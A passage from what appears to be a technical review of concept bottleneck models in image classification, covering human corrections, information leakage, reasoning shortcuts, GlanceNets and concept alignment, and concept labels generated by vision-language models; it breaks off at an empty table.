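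The new loss may also help when a property is hidden. When the researchers covered a bird's belly in one photograph, the ordinary model gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.01, as if the belly were visibly another colour. The model trained with the new loss gave 0.53.

### The person who is never wrong

Most experiments on corrections take the corrected values from the dataset instead of from a person. Koh and colleagues call this source "an oracle", because it returns the true value of any concept. Their finding that two corrections greatly improved the knee predictions therefore assumes a radiologist who always agrees with the recorded values. The recovery that Park and colleagues report after training on wrong labels and the gains on the birds that Park reports for the latent-class model depend on the same assumption about whoever makes the corrections.

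In the bird dataset, the oracle's values describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so even someone who described the photograph perfectly would help the model less than the simulation suggests.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a "human intervention" test that needs no human. The model classifies an image from a written caption. For photographs from the 20 classes with the most errors, the researchers added the most important concept of the true class to each caption, and accuracy on flowers rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. A person could choose that concept reliably only by already knowing the flower, so the test shows that the classifier responds to the caption but does not show that people can correct its mistakes.

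Mistakes matter more if a system reuses or spreads corrections. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores people's corrections and applies them to later cases, and it explicitly assumes the corrections are right. A wrong correction could therefore affect many predictions. In Park's model, a wrong answer about one concept also shifts the estimates of the others, although Park reports that the model handled user mistakes well in tests.

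Corrections helped less in the few tests that used imperfect answers. Park and colleagues found that models trained on the original labels could tolerate a few wrong corrections, while models trained on corrupted labels lost much more accuracy. In the robot task described earlier, corrections from an expert source helped far less than perfect ones. The CUB-S experiments used answers from real people, and some of those answers made the predictions worse.

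A system could treat an answer as evidence instead of letting it overrule the model. Suppose a model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.2, and a user who is right 80% of the time says that the wing is black. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

An oracle's answer would have set the concept's probability to 1, but an answer from a user who is right 95% of the time sets it to 0.83. The calculation requires an estimate of each user's reliability, which varied widely in CUB-S, and it assumes that the user and the model make mistakes independently. If a branch hides the wing from both, the user's answer adds much less. This is one reason some researchers train models to decide when to defer to a person.

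## When a concept carries more information than its label

Even if annotators never made mistakes and never had doubts, a model could learn something other than what they meant. Marconato and colleagues describe and reject a plausible argument to the contrary. According to that argument, if the labels are unbiased and plentiful, and the model can represent the true relation between images and labels, training should produce a concept predictor that agrees with the labels, so the learned concept should be the intended one.

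A model's concept outputs can agree with the human labels and still carry other information. A yes-or-no label has two values, while the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and many different numbers count as the same right answer. The number can therefore vary with things unrelated to the concept, which is called leakage. The labels also don't determine what the model outputs for images unlike those in the training data.

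In theory, unlimited training would push a concept's predicted probability to exactly 0 or 1 when the image clearly shows whether the concept is present, but real training stops well before that. If a branch hides the wing, even a perfect probability for "black wing" has to depend on the beak and the rest of the bird.

### A difference the concept does not name

Take two equally common species that both have black wings. For "black wing", a model outputs 0.90 for every bird of species A and 0.99 for every bird of species B. Both values are right at the usual threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But suppose the head computes

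score for species B = 100 × (value − 0.945).

The score is −4.5 for a bird of species A and 4.5 for a bird of species B, so the head gives species B a probability of 1% for the first bird and 99% for the second. The head is using the concept to separate the two species, even though they don't differ on it.

Joint training rewards the model for giving the two species different concept probabilities. If it output 0.99 for both, the head could do no better than chance, and the task loss would be ln 2 = 0.69. Outputting 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other cuts the task loss to 0.01 and raises the average concept loss by only 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the weight Koh and colleagues used for the bird task, that increase adds 0.0005 to the total loss.

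Rounding both values to 1 removes the difference, and so does a correction. If a user correctly confirms that a bird of species A has black wings, the value becomes 1 and the score rises to 5.5. The model's prediction then changes from species A, the right answer, to species B, with a probability above 99%.

### Useful concepts that should be useless

Leakage does not require joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits. They then froze it and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using its two outputs. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always absent and the true values would have been worthless for the task. The head should have been right half the time, but it reached 69%. (Marconato and colleagues describe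 the experiment differently, with concepts learned from 4s and 5s and then applied to other digits. They conclude that a model should reject unfamiliar inputs.)

A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the predictor's boundary between "yes" and "no". One digit may look slightly more like a 4 than another, and the head can use that difference. The output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone was enough to separate odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

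In a second experiment, on artificial data with three concepts, a head trained on the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy. A head trained on the concept predictor's outputs reached 95.9%, even though the predictor was right about the concepts only 87.0% of the time. When Mahinpei and colleagues changed only the function at the predictor's output, the second head's accuracy fell to 89.5%. They warn against treating such accuracy as evidence about the concepts themselves, because a predicted probability of tremor can be a good sign of Parkinson's disease even if tremor itself is not.

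In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Independent and sequential models had errors fairly close to those obtained from the true concept. A joint model's single number for "bone spur" must therefore have contained a good deal of information about the rest of the knee.

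### Where the evidence for a concept lies

A concept value can also be right for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to find the pixels that most affected each bird concept. For "wing pattern", these pixels covered the entire bird in both the independent and joint models. For "leg colour", they did not include the leg. The researchers suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves. However, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the maps generally missed the regions a person would consider relevant.

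Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a more direct test by blacking out parts of the image. Covering the part of a bird that a concept describes changed the concept's predicted value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. The model still predicted the right tail colour when the tail was hidden, because it inferred the colour from the head or body. Class-level labels encourage this because they include tail colour even when the tail isn't visible.

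Raman and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage. They test which pixels affect a concept value, whereas leakage concerns what information the value contains. The two often occur together, but a model that predicts tail colour from the head could still output a plain yes or no that carries no extra information. Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced this reliance on other parts of the image, because a model can't predict the tail from the body when similar bodies have many kinds of tail.

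### When the list is incomplete

Leakage is most likely when the concept labels leave out information the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent numbers, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. They gave a jointly trained model concept labels for only the first two. If exactly one of those is positive, the answer depends on the third. This happens in half the cases, so a model using only the true concepts could reach an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number with an area of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a concept without leakage.

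A concept bottleneck model assumes that once the concepts are known, the image adds nothing about the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces leakage to cases where this assumption fails. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the assumption into a completeness score:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

The numerator, I(y; c), is the mutual information between the answer and the concepts, which measures how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the answer. The denominator measures how much knowing both the concepts and the image reduces it. A score of 1 means that the image provides no information about the answer beyond what the concepts provide.

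Soft models leak even on the bird list, which is complete by this measure. Havasi and colleagues attribute the leakage to predicting each concept separately. Fur and scales exclude each other, but a model that predicts them separately can't represent that, so the head learns to compensate by using the exact probabilities.

### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is a hard model, whose head receives only zeros and ones. Havasi and colleagues also built an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept in turn, taking the earlier ones into account. The table shows their results on the birds. The first column counts only photographs with all 112 concepts right, so it is stricter than ordinary concept accuracy.

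| | All concepts right | Species right | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% | 0.9 hours |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 0.9 hours |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 hours |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 hours |

The autoregressive model identifies species almost as accurately as the joint model and predicts the birds' attributes far better, but it takes about five times as long to train. Leakage doesn't explain every difference in the table. The concept predictors in the independent model and the plain hard model are trained with the same objective, so the gap between 48.1% and 68.0% must have another cause, perhaps the longer training.

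Hard concepts can't provide information that is missing from the concept list, so Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of yes-or-no values that the model learns without labels (100 of them for the birds). Nobody knows what these values mean. With part of the concept list removed, the side channel made the hard model as accurate as the soft joint one. A user who wants an answer based only on named concepts can have the model average out the side channel, but then loses the extra accuracy.

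Hard concept values, which are only zero or one, can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random dividing lines through a set of digit images and treated the side of each line an image fell on as a concept. A model given one hundred of these meaningless concepts told odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy when the values were hard and 92% when they were soft. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, propose computing soft values with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off. They report that these values contain no leaked information.

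Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, make room for extra information instead of removing it. For each concept j, the head receives a mixture of the two lists described earlier, eⱼ⁺ for "present" and eⱼ⁻ for "absent":

eⱼ = pⱼ eⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ) eⱼ⁻.

A correction sets pⱼ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two lists. Because both lists depend on the image, the additional information remains after the correction, whereas it was lost in the two-species example. But a person who reads only pⱼ doesn't see what the lists contain. In tests by Raman and colleagues on simple shapes, covering the relevant shape changed an ordinary model's concept values by 0.50, and covering an unrelated shape changed them by 0.05. The embedding model's values changed by 0.38 and 0.36, respectively.

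The latent-class model described earlier, which Park published in November 2026, returns to zeros and ones. It computes the probability of a set of concept values c from its typical combinations:

P(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ P(cⱼ | k, x).

Here πₖ(x) is the probability that image x belongs to combination k, within which the concepts are independent. Earrings and necklaces, for example, occur together because dressed-up people tend to wear both, not because one leads to the other. With ten combinations, a training step takes two to three times as long as for a hard model, and a correction takes a few milliseconds. When simulated users were wrong 20% of the time and the models took this rate into account, this model's accuracy on the birds, averaged over the series of corrections, was 93.7%, and no competing model exceeded 84.0%. The model still needs labels, and when 70% of them were missing, an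 older model of concept dependencies named more species correctly.

Park reports that the model does not leak. Its head learns from zeros and ones sampled from the predicted probabilities, which severely limits leakage. In the two-species example, a value of 0.90 would become a 1 in 90% of samples and a value of 0.99 in 99%, so the average predictions for the two species could differ by at most 9 percentage points instead of 98. Sampling alone does not rule out leakage, because small differences in many concepts could still add up.

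### Is leakage always harmful?

Most of this literature treats leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than it could be.

The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model named 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept accuracy (an area under the ROC curve of 0.937, against 0.939). Its training included an extra term, the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

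average of L_Y(f(g(x) with all concepts corrected), y).

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that when the concept list is incomplete, several leaky models, including this one without the term, hardly respond to corrections, but adding the term makes them respond. Correcting concepts at random during training has a similar effect in embedding models.

Leakage is "benign", in this account, if two conditions hold. The part of the model's values that a correction leaves unchanged must contain all the information in the image about the answer that the concepts don't provide, and the part that a correction overwrites must contain the information in the concept itself. The extra term enforces the first condition directly. Espinosa Zarlenga expects the second to follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, but offers only indirect evidence. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for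 each species in the leaky model's head were also among the five largest in the independent model's head. The overlap was 4.5 between two runs of the independent model and 2.0 for the leaky model without the extra term.

The objection to leakage is that a person who sees "fur: 0.9" can't tell whether the model found fur or is encoding something else. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete list of concepts. But a hard model's 22 values account for every answer it gives, including the wrong ones. Most of the leaky model's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from the 500 unnamed values, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't measure the combined influence of those 500 values.

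Which model is better therefore depends on what it is for. Someone who wants accurate answers and a way to correct them has good reason to accept leakage. The radiologist who sets a bone spur to "absent" to see whether the model would still rate the knee as severe has less reason to accept it, since traces of the spur may remain in the unnamed values. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the danger that leaked information fails on unfamiliar images, treating it as a problem of neural networks in general. But the danger matters in practice, since correcting the concepts on the speckled bird photographs described earlier did not repair the models that used leaked information.

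### Right answers from the wrong concepts

With leakage, the model has concept labels and its predictions match them. When labels are few or absent, a model can get the task right using the wrong concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its designers write this rule into the head and train the rest of the model only on whether the car should stop. The model may then report "red light" whenever it detects either one and never report a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should, so the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the error. If a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the car will drive at pedestrians because the model never reports them.

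A scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. To make the right stopping decision, the model must predict neither when neither is present. In each of the other three cases, it can predict any of the three combinations that make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to map scenes to concepts that always lead to the right decision, and only one of them gets both concepts right in every scene.

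In most concept bottleneck models the head is learned too, which makes more shortcuts possible. A model could use "black wing" to mean "no black wing" and still make the same predictions by reversing the sign of the weight and adjusting the bias, since wz + b equals −w(1 − z) + (b + w). In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to this case and derive conditions under which training must recover both the intended concepts and the intended head. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) had also found shortcuts hard to prevent in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Some later methods aim instead to make a model unsure of concepts that its task does not determine.

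Concept labels directly rule out shortcuts. In the driving example, labelling one scene with only a pedestrian reduces the 27 possibilities to nine, and labelling one scene of each remaining kind leaves only the intended one. This count is correct if the model treats all scenes with the same contents alike. But a real network can identify the labelled pedestrian correctly and still mistake another pedestrian for a red light, so it needs more labels.

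## GlanceNets and alignment from partly labelled data

A concept label gives the right value for one image, but it doesn't define what would make the learned concept right for unlabelled images. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues propose such a definition, which they call alignment, and a model designed to meet it when only part of the training data has concept labels.

### What counts as an aligned concept

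The definition starts from the set of factors that determine an image. In a portrait, these include hair colour, the tilt of the head and the lighting. People have words for only some factors. Factors may be correlated, as grey hair and glasses are because both become more common with age. But the definition assumes that each factor can change on its own, as when someone puts on glasses and their hair stays the same colour.

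Learned concepts are aligned with the factors people understand if they meet two conditions. Each concept must depend on only one factor (disentanglement), and its value must move in only one direction as that factor increases (monotonicity).

Take a learned concept that a developer has named "dark hair", with the value

z = 0.5 × hair darkness + 0.5 × head tilt,

where both factors run from 0 to 1. A blond person with a fully tilted head and a black-haired person with an upright head both get 0.5. The concept is not disentangled, because tilting the head changes its value while the hair stays the same.

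A concept that is 0 for blond hair, 1 for brown and 0 for black depends on hair colour alone, but it isn't monotonic, and a user who reads a 0 can't tell blond hair from black. A concept that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as hair gets darker does count as aligned, since a user can learn to read it backwards. Two concepts may also track the same factor.

The leaky "black wing" concept in the two-species example fails this test too, because its value changes while the wing colour doesn't.

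To measure alignment, Marconato and colleagues use labelled test images to fit a weighted sum of the learned concepts to each factor. They then check how each concept's weights are spread over the factors, ignoring plus and minus signs:

alignment = 1 − Σⱼ ρⱼ Hⱼ.

Hⱼ is the entropy of concept j's weights, which is 0 if all the weight is on one factor and 1 if it is spread evenly over all factors. ρⱼ is concept j's share of the total weight.

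Suppose a model has the mixed concept above, z₁, and a second concept, z₂, that equals head tilt exactly. The fit then gives head tilt = z₂ and hair darkness = 2z₁ − z₂. All of z₁'s weight goes to hair, and z₂'s weight is split evenly between hair and tilt. Each concept has half of the total weight, so the alignment is 1 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5. The mixing lowers the score, but the penalty falls on z₂, the pure concept, so the score is better suited to comparing whole models than to finding the faulty concept. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* adds that the measure can't account for relationships that are monotonic but not linear.

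### Why some labels are unavoidable

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can discover factors such as hair colour and head tilt in portraits from arbitrary unlabelled data, however much of it there is.

The simplest case has two independent factors, hair darkness h and head tilt t, which both follow the standard normal distribution. Define two new numbers:

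s = (h + t)/√2,  d = (h − t)/√2.

The variables s and d are also independent and follow the same distribution as h and t. Anyone who knows s and d can work out h and t, so a process that starts from s and d can produce exactly the same images, equally often, as one that starts from h and t. A model that has learned s and d mixes hair with tilt in both of its concepts, yet it describes the images just as well as one that has learned h and t. More images can't show which pair a model has learned, because either process would have produced them.

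The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors, and to distributions for which a simple rotation would not work, such as the uniform distribution. It shows that infinitely many completely mixed alternatives always exist.

Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets. Settings and random starting conditions seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

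Images alone cannot guarantee alignment, because alignment requires disentanglement. Task labels add some information, but in the driving example, 27 ways of assigning concepts fitted the task labels equally well.

A few concept labels can help a great deal. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four image collections whose underlying factors are known. They labelled either 100 or 1,000 images, and 100 is about 0.01% of the largest collection. A developer can use the labels in training, or train many models without them and use the labels only to choose the best one. With 100 labelled images, using the labels in training gave the better result in 70.5% of trials.

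The labels didn't have to be precise. Training with them still did better in 64.8% of trials when each factor had at most five different values, and in 67.5% when each value had a 10% chance of being random. The advantage disappeared when only two of the factors had labels. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors roughly rather than a few accurately.

These results are encouraging, but the images came with exact records of the factors behind them, so nobody had to make judgments such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown.

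### How a GlanceNet works

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the image from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the decoder uses a code drawn at random from the distribution these define. Training also penalises differences between this distribution and one fixed in advance, called the prior. This penalty helps ensure that nearby codes produce similar images.

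A GlanceNet divides the code into two parts. The first contains the concepts, and only these go to the head. The second contains factors that people have no names for, and only the decoder uses it. For example, the decoder may need the direction of the light to reconstruct a portrait. The model can store this in the second part instead of mixing it into the concept "dark hair".

The prior has one cloud of codes per class, centred on that class's prototype, whereas the usual prior has a single cloud around zero. Training adjusts the prototypes together with the networks.

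For an image x with code z and task label y, training minimises

−log p(x | z) − log p(y | concepts) + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) + γ Ω(z, g).

The first term is large if the decoder rebuilds the image badly, and the second is large if the head gives the right answer a low probability. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution for this image and the cloud for its class. The last term, Ω, is the cross-entropy between the concept values and the concept labels g. Only images with concept labels contribute to Ω, and these may come from a separate dataset. The other terms need only images and task labels.

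An image without concept labels therefore contributes more to a GlanceNet than to a concept bottleneck model. Both models learn from its task label, but the GlanceNet also has to rebuild the image, which requires a code that describes how images vary. It can rebuild images equally well from h and t or from s and d, and concept labels help it choose between these pairs. If it stores s under "dark hair", its value for a labelled portrait with dark hair and an upright head differs from the label, and Ω penalises the difference.

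The settings that Marconato and colleagues chose suggest that much of the alignment comes from the concept labels. Researchers often raised β well above 1 in earlier variational autoencoders to encourage disentanglement, but in this study values near 1 gave the best alignment, which Marconato and colleagues attribute to the concept labels. They gave the concept labels as much weight as the task labels in one experiment and seven times as much in another.

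### Better alignment from the same labels

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with jointly trained concept bottleneck models that had the same encoder and the same number of concepts. They used three datasets:

- dSprites has 737,280 small black-and-white images of simple shapes, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position.
- MPI3D has about 1.4 million images of objects held by a robotic arm, again covering every combination of its factors.
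- CelebA has the celebrity photographs. The researchers kept about 127,000 of them and the ten attributes that concept bottleneck models predicted best, including several hair colours.

The experiments used concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images in each dataset, for a total of 15 settings. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 settings, and task accuracy was comparable in 14. The alignment gap reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8 points with all the labels, but the two models were about equal with 10% of them. With 1%, neither model's concepts corresponded well to the attributes.

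The same percentage means very different numbers of labels in different datasets. One per cent of the training images is about 5,900 for dSprites and 11,000 for MPI3D, and both models were already well aligned at that level. For CelebA it is at most 1,270 photographs. This is more than ten times the 100 labelled images that had helped Locatello and colleagues, so photographs of people seem to need far more labels than artificial images. The CelebA photographs don't cover every combination of attributes, and the ten attributes leave out most of what is in the picture.

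GlanceNets did better on CelebA with a quarter of the labels, which still requires people to label ten attributes in up to 32,000 photographs. At 7.64 seconds per answer, the same rate as for the birds, that would take about 670 hours. This is a lot of work, though far less than the roughly 2,700 hours needed to label the full set.

On CelebA, the GlanceNet was better aligned, but the two models predicted the attributes equally well at nearly every level of labelling, so a developer who checked only concept accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the GlanceNet.

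The comparison also doesn't show which part of the GlanceNet improved the alignment. In the main tests, the code had as many numbers as there were labelled factors, leaving no second part for unnamed factors. When Marconato and colleagues enlarged the code for CelebA from 10 numbers to 20 or 40, alignment improved further, which supports giving other information its own part of the code. But the version with 40 numbers had an additional penalty that encourages the numbers to be independent.

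### Refusing unfamiliar images

Marconato and colleagues view leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. In their account, it occurs when factors that were fixed in the training data, while others varied, begin to vary once the model is in use. More labels for the factors that varied during training can't prevent this. If the two groups of factors are related, more accurate concepts may even carry more information about the factors that were fixed.

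GlanceNets use open-set recognition to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes seen in training. A GlanceNet rejects an image if its code is too far from every prototype or if the reconstructed image differs too much from the original. Both limits come from the training data, with 95% of each class falling within that class's distance limit and 95% of all training images falling below the reconstruction error limit. Together, the two checks therefore reject at most 10% of the training images.

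*Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020) describes a similar rule, which uses the probability of a code under each class instead of its distance from a prototype. Checking both the code and the reconstruction error makes sense because the two checks detect different problems. A model trained on handwritten 4s and 5s may give a 3 a code far from both prototypes. It may give an 8 a code close to one of them, but then the decoder produces something like a 4 or a 5, and the reconstruction error shows that the image is unfamiliar.

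The main test was their version of the odd-or-even digits experiment, with concepts learned from 4s and 5s. A second test used dSprites. The models learned shape, size and rotation from images in which the shape was always near the centre. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a classifier on its concept values to tell whether a shape was near the bottom-left or the top-right corner. The concepts should have been useless for this. In both tests, the measure was

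leakage = 2 × |accuracy − ½|,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. When the GlanceNet rejected an image, the researchers gave it a random answer.

| | Concept bottleneck model | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: leakage | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| Digits: accuracy | 64% | 65% | 51% |
| Shapes: leakage | 80% | 98% | close to 0 |
| Shapes: accuracy | 90% | 99% | about 50% |

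Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet leaked slightly more than the concept bottleneck model on the digits and considerably more on the shapes. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement alone are not enough to prevent leakage.

The figures in the last column are low largely because of how the test counts rejections. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits. If it had rejected the same number at random and answered the rest with 65% accuracy, its overall accuracy would have been 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 65% = 52%, and its leakage less than 5%. A model that rejected every image would have had no leakage. To reach 51% overall, the GlanceNet must have been right about 57% of the time on the digits it accepted, so some information still leaked on those digits.

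Rejecting an image withholds an answer but doesn't change the concept. That is the best response when someone gives a knee model an x-ray of an ankle. But a hospital that buys a new x-ray machine wants the model to keep working, which it can't do if it rejects every image from that machine. Both leakage tests consisted entirely of unfamiliar images, so they don't show how often the model would mistakenly reject a new image of a 4 or 5.

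Rejection also does nothing about leakage in familiar images, such as those of the two black-winged species. There a GlanceNet depends on its concepts being well aligned. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, which the same three researchers published in 2023, proves that perfect alignment would be enough. It defines leakage Λ as the advantage of the best predictor that sees the concepts over the best one that sees nothing, measured by the average log-probability of the right answer. If the answer Y depends only on factors that the concepts should not contain, then

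I(concepts; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(other factors; Y),

where I is mutual information. In the test with shapes, position determines the answer completely, so if both corners are equally common, Λ can be as high as ln 2, or 0.69. If the concepts contain no information about position, Λ is zero. Aligned concepts contain none by definition.

This makes alignment a sufficient goal, but a trained model reaches it only approximately. The proof also applies only where the concepts are aligned, and a model trained on shapes at the centre is not guaranteed to stay aligned when the shapes move to the edges. The 2023 work therefore still recommends detecting unfamiliar inputs and handling them separately.

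### Whose concepts they are

The 2022 definition compares the model's concepts with the factors that produce an image. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* calls this a major downside of GlanceNets, because the comparison should be with the concepts of the person using the model. For example, an apple looks ripe because of biological processes that few people understand, but people describe it as "red", which is not one of those causes. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients, so an explanation that is clear to the doctor can be useless to a patient.

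The new definition is based on a thought experiment in which a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept in their own vocabulary. The person turns the knob for "hair colour" and watches the model's values. If one value changes, and always in the same direction, the person can name it "hair colour". If that value also changes with the knob for head tilt, no single name fits. Disentanglement and monotonicity are the conditions that let the person name the model's values in this way.

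The researchers don't claim that alignment guarantees understanding. A person may still misread an explanation made of aligned concepts if it is too long or they aren't paying attention. Perfect alignment isn't strictly necessary either, since people often communicate well despite small differences in what they mean by a word. If a model only sorts apples, its concept "red" has to match the user's idea of red in apples, but it doesn't matter what the model would call blue.

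The 2023 work also relaxes the assumption that factors can change independently. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, for example, so a model that represents both temperature and colour should show the colour changing when someone raises the temperature. Other factors form natural groups, such as the two coordinates of an object's position. A model may mix the factors in a group, such as by representing position as a distance and an angle, if a person can still follow what happens. Mixing unrelated factors, like the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky, would be much harder to follow.

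The revised definition therefore requires each group of learned values to depend on only one group of human concepts, in a way that a person can predict. GlanceNets were not designed for the harder cases, which the researchers say need new methods. They also found no existing measure of alignment that works when the concepts depend on one another.

Defining concepts by the user's vocabulary makes labels harder to get, because the people who labelled the celebrity and bird images may not use words the way a particular user does. One suggestion is to train on these general labels first, then adjust the model with a few labels from the user. Another is to ask the user only about the least aligned concepts, but nobody yet knew how to estimate alignment without a full set of labels.

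Alignment can also reduce the number of labels needed later to name the values inside a trained network. Matching ℓ yes-or-no concepts to those values may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples if the network mixes the concepts, but only a number proportional to ℓ if it is aligned. For ten concepts, a network that mixes them may need up to 1,024 examples, while an aligned one needs a few dozen at most.

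### Right concepts with the wrong head

Alignment concerns only the concepts, so a model can still combine correct concepts in the wrong way. Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrated this with a task of telling whether the sum of two handwritten digits was odd. The training pairs covered every combination of even and odd except an even digit followed by an odd one.

A model could score perfectly on these pairs by representing each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, and subtracting the second value from the first. The result is 1 for odd followed by even and 0 for the other training pairs. For even followed by odd, it is −1, a value the head was not trained on.

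With concept labels for every digit, the concept bottleneck model had an F1 of 0.97 on the familiar kinds of pair but only 0.40 on the missing kind. When the researchers also trained the head directly on true digits and their answers, the F1 on the missing kind rose to 0.97. With neither the concept labels nor this extra training, it was 0.01. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore require both the concepts and the head to be right, which is a stricter standard than alignment.

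Their experiments also raise doubts about whether the decoder helps. In theory, having to rebuild the image should stop a model from merging different concepts, because it can't redraw a 3 if it has stored only "odd". But adding a reconstruction penalty to a concept bottleneck model improved neither the concepts nor the head on this task, whereas concept labels improved both. This is consistent with the GlanceNet results, because Bortolotti and colleagues measured how accurately the models predicted concepts, and GlanceNets had no advantage in accuracy on CelebA either. They add that reconstruction becomes impractical for larger images. The GlanceNet experiments used images at most 64 pixels wide, and even at that size the decoder failed to reproduce hats and bald heads faithfully.

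Other models have used parts of the same approach. CoLiDR, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), also uses a variational autoencoder, but it learns its factors without concept labels and maps them to concepts in a later stage. By the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, those factors may be mixtures, which the later stage would have to separate. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes models meant to make learned concepts explicit enough for people to inspect.

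Recent work still finds that some supervision is needed. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) splits alignment into four properties and reports that common training objectives capture only some of them. The best results came from combining several objectives with minimal supervision. In an overview of reasoning shortcuts revised in August 2026, Marconato and colleagues still list preventing wrong concepts without a significant labelling cost as an open problem. Some of these researchers have since turned to vision-language models for most of the labels, and *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) refines such labels with a few human annotations.

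## Concept labels produced by other models

A developer can also get concept labels without asking people. In many recent concept bottleneck models, a language model generates the concept vocabulary and a vision-language model labels which concepts each training image shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) calls these models VLM-CBMs. They need only images with task labels, so they suit the many tasks that have no concept labels. But the meaning of the name "black wing" then depends on which images the vision-language model labels as showing a black wing.

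To build a bird classifier, for example, a developer first prompts a language model for visible features that identify each species, such as "black wings" and "a thick beak". She removes duplicates and phrases that repeat the species name. A vision-language model then compares every training photograph with every remaining phrase. In most versions, she next trains a concept predictor to reproduce the results, freezes it, and trains a linear head on its outputs. A penalty in this last step pushes most of the head's weights to zero, which keeps the explanations short.

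The language model usually writes its list of concepts without seeing any of the images. Debole and colleagues looked through bird vocabularies that earlier researchers had generated and filtered, and still found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". A photograph can't show a bird's voice, but the vision-language model still scores the phrase, and the head can use that score.

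Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent this by giving the language model GPT-4o the name of each class and several photographs of it. They then drop any concept that doesn't match even the best-fitting images of its class.

### A score, an answer or a box

The best-known methods differ in what the vision-language model records for each image and concept.

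| | Labelling model | Concept label | Use of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
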